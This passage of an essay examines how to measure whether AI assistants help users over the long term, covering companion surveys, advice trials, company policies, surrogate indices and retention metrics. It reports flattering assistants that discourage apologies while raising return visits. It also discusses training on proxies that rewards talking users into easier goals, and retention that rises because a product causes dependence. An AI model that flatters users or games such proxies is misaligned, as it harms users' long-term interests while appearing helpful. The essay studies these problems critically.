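*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, and less contact with other people appeared to account for it. But the researchers did not assign people to use companions, so another cause, such as the end of a marriage, could lead someone to see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. Statistical corrections for the 63 per cent who did not answer the second survey also rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

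The same problem can arise inside a randomised trial. The advice trial randomly assigned the topic of conversation, but people decided for themselves whether to act on the advice. Those who followed the assistant's advice improved more than those who ignored it, but people who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved at least as much. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who act on advice may have been more ready to change, so their greater improvement may not show that the advice worked.

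Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI raised productivity early on but gradually eroded expertise. A year is long enough to notice a slow change that would not show up in a three-week trial. They also report that AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have moderate social networks, and that rehearsing a difficult conversation with an assistant can give someone more confidence in the real one. Carefully designed tutoring programs have improved learning, but assistants that just give the answer can leave students with a false sense of competence.

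Experts also rate AI advice fairly favourably. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies, with 210 participants in total, in which experts compared AI advice with the most popular replies on Reddit. The experts ranked the AI advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. Their rankings are better evidence than a user's thumbs-up, because an expert may foresee consequences that the user doesn't. But the experts judged only the text of the advice, and the advice trial shows that people can follow apparently sensible advice without feeling better a few weeks later.

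### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. It says that Claude should give appropriate weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and should not encourage reliance that the user would not endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, for example, so writing it for them is fine. The constitution also describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and says that Claude should generally lean towards respecting a user's choice if a legal activity endangers only that user.

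OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) starts from the user's own aims. If a conversation seems to be heading away from their broader, long-term goals, the assistant should briefly point this out and then respect their decision. The document also tells the assistant not to flatter people or encourage them to withdraw from others or depend on it emotionally.

Anthropic gives the user's later well-being some weight of its own in the weighted sum that serves as the assistant's objective. OpenAI mostly asks the assistant to remind the user of the weight he gives it himself. The two policies could differ for a user like Frank, who consistently discounts his future and has no long-term goal for an assistant to mention. Under Anthropic's policy, the assistant would still have some reason to mention how he might fare next year. Frank would probably make the final decision under either policy.

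Neither company names a horizon or a discount rate. "Appropriate weight" could mean almost anything from a gentle reminder to a persistent campaign, so training has to determine what the text leaves open. If that training relies on immediate ratings, it may favour near-term well-being. The eleven models that Cheng and colleagues tested included models from both companies, but these predated Anthropic's 2026 text.

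Anderson and colleagues suggest that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. A user could choose between a concierge that does what he asks, a collaborator that thinks with him and a coach that challenges him. The coach would have to explain its objections in terms of his own goals, and he could overrule it or switch it off. This answers much of the worry about paternalism, since he has asked to be challenged. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. The people who most need a coach may also be the least likely to choose one, as the popularity of the flattering assistant suggests.

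### Surveys after a delay

The obvious way to correct for feedback given too early is to ask again later. Anderson and colleagues propose voluntary follow-ups after days or weeks, using established questionnaires. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate their models, and would train on them only after showing that the answers were reliable.

Measuring users' well-being after a year takes a year, and by then the company will probably have replaced the model. Detecting small effects also requires many users. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, a simple trial needs about 1,570 people in each group. For an effect of 0.01, which may be more than a small change in an assistant's tone would produce, it needs about 157,000 in each group. Large companies have enough users for that, but they would have to collect personal information from every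 participant, and Anderson and colleagues accept that this is a serious risk to privacy.

People who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose an assistant makes 600 users better off by 1 unit each and 400 worse off by 2, so that the average user loses 0.2. If half of the harmed users don't reply and everyone else does, the survey will show an average gain of 0.25. Studies often lose this large a share of their participants. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a 28-day randomised trial that recruited 2,539 people, only 981 of whom completed it.

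People who do answer rely on memory, which can leave out much of what they felt, as it did for the colonoscopy patients. They may also have adapted, or the assistant may have changed what they want.

### Judgement on reflection

To avoid acting on passing reactions, a designer might ask what the user thinks after careful reflection. Anthropic's test for acceptable reliance appeals to this kind of judgement. But someone has to decide how the user will reflect, and that choice can affect what they conclude.

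*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers, some by talking to GPT-4o and others by writing in a journal. The researchers ran it first with students and then with a national online sample. Those who talked to the AI ended up less committed to their career plans.

It is unclear whether losing commitment to a career after talking with a chatbot is good for a student. He has gained if he discovers that he never wanted to be a lawyer, but if he merely picks up doubts from the chatbot, he may have lost a career that would have suited him. In either case, what he would endorse on reflection depends on how he reflects, and an assistant that guides his reflection can influence how he judges it. A safer check would let him reflect without the assistant, perhaps with a friend who has no stake in the result.

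### Early indicators and the surrogate index

A designer who can't wait for a distant outcome can try to predict it from early signs. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues combine several early measures into a single forecast. The researcher needs older records that include both the early measures and the later outcome, and uses them to estimate a formula that predicts the outcome from the measures. She then runs a new trial, records only the early measures, and applies the formula to each group. In a test on a Californian job-training scheme, a year and a half of employment records was enough to estimate the scheme's effect on employment over nine years.

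Suppose a developer has records of past users which show that

well-being after a year = 4 + 0.1 × satisfaction + 0.5 × progress

where satisfaction with the assistant and progress towards the user's own goals are scores out of 10 after two weeks. The developer then randomly assigns new users to a flattering assistant or a candid one.

| | Flattering | Candid |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after two weeks | 8 | 6 |
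| Progress after two weeks | 2 | 4 |
| Predicted well-being after a year | 5.8 | 6.6 |

The flattering assistant would score higher on satisfaction alone, but the candid one scores higher on the index because, among past users, progress predicted later well-being much better than satisfaction did.

The forecast is reliable only if the assistant affects later well-being entirely through these two measures, and if the measures still predict later well-being as they did before. Suppose the candid assistant raises progress partly by doing its users' work for them, so they lose skills and end the year 1 unit worse off than the formula predicts. Their true score is then 5.6, below the 5.8 of the flattering assistant's users, but the index still shows 6.6. Training on the index makes such errors more likely, because it rewards any way of raising the progress score, including persuading people to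 set easier goals.

Improving a short-term measure can worsen the long-term outcome it predicts. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors gave patients drugs that suppressed these heartbeats. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial later compared the drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs.

The same mistake can happen in everyday care. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, imagine an older person who misses a dose of medicine. A system that counts doses would send another reminder, even though she may be confused, having side effects or deliberately refusing. In the last two cases, getting her to take the pill would improve the count but might harm her. The paper proposes judging such systems by what the person can understand, decide and do over time, which is closer to the real aim but much harder to measure.

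Anderson and colleagues also describe indicators that take less effort and that developers could apply to a single answer, such as whether it expresses sympathy for the user without endorsing his conclusion. A method that takes more work is to train a program to predict from part of a conversation how the whole will turn out. In both cases, somebody must first follow real people for long enough to find out whether the indicator predicts anything that matters. That long study is hard to avoid, but a good indicator can save the developer from repeating it for every new model.

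### Whether people come back

Many companies measure *retention*, the share of users who keep returning. It is easy to measure, covers months instead of minutes, and can expose short-sighted tactics such as clickbait.

Retention can also rise because the product does harm. If an assistant leaves someone less able to write a letter or make up with a friend, they will need it more next month. In the experiments on conflicts, the flattering answers that made people less willing to apologise also made them more likely to return. Denton and colleagues describe how developers of recommender systems moved from counting clicks to measuring long-term retention, which the developers called long-term value. The new measure covered a longer period but still measured benefit to the platform.

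Success can lower retention too. A physiotherapist whose patient recovers loses a patient. In the trial of going without AI, the people who had abstained for two weeks said a fortnight later that they were using it less than the control group, and they were also less lonely. A company would have recorded them as a loss. (Their ChatGPT logs showed no significant difference from the control group's, so the change may have been smaller than they thought.)

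One way to tell usefulness from dependence is to see how people manage without the product for a while, as Zhao and colleagues did. But this can also mislead, just as a man's trouble seeing without his glasses doesn't mean the glasses have harmed him. A more revealing test would compare how well people manage without the assistant now with how well they managed before they first used it.

### Signs of a badly set horizon

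Each of these measures can mislead, so a caregiver or designer should also look for signs that the time horizon is wrong. The table lists some that an outsider could notice.

| What to look at | Horizon set too short | Horizon set too long |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for comfort | The caregiver grants every one, even when the later harm is plain | The caregiver refuses small pleasures that would do no lasting harm |
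| Recurring problems | The same worry returns each week and gets the same soothing answer | The promised improvement is always due after the next review |
| The person's abilities | He does less for himself each month | He keeps practising skills that he will not live to use |
| Complaints | He rarely complains, but later surveys show no progress | He complains of lectures, or stops telling the caregiver things |
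| The caregiver's reasons | She mentions only how he feels today | She relies on distant benefits that nobody could check |

None of these signs is conclusive. A man may do less for himself each month because he has a progressive illness, and a teenager may complain of lectures from an excellent parent. For the man with twelve weeks to live, soothing answers and a horizon that ends with his life are both right. The signs are most informative when someone has looked for another explanation and found none.

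A caregiver can make the last sign in the table easier to check by predicting something that should happen soon if her long-run plan is working. Before the man with the broken hip begins his exercises, the nurse might write down that he should be able to cross the ward with a stick by week six. If he can, she has some evidence that the plan will help him over the next thirty years, which she won't be there to see. If he can't, she should say so rather than move the date to week twelve.
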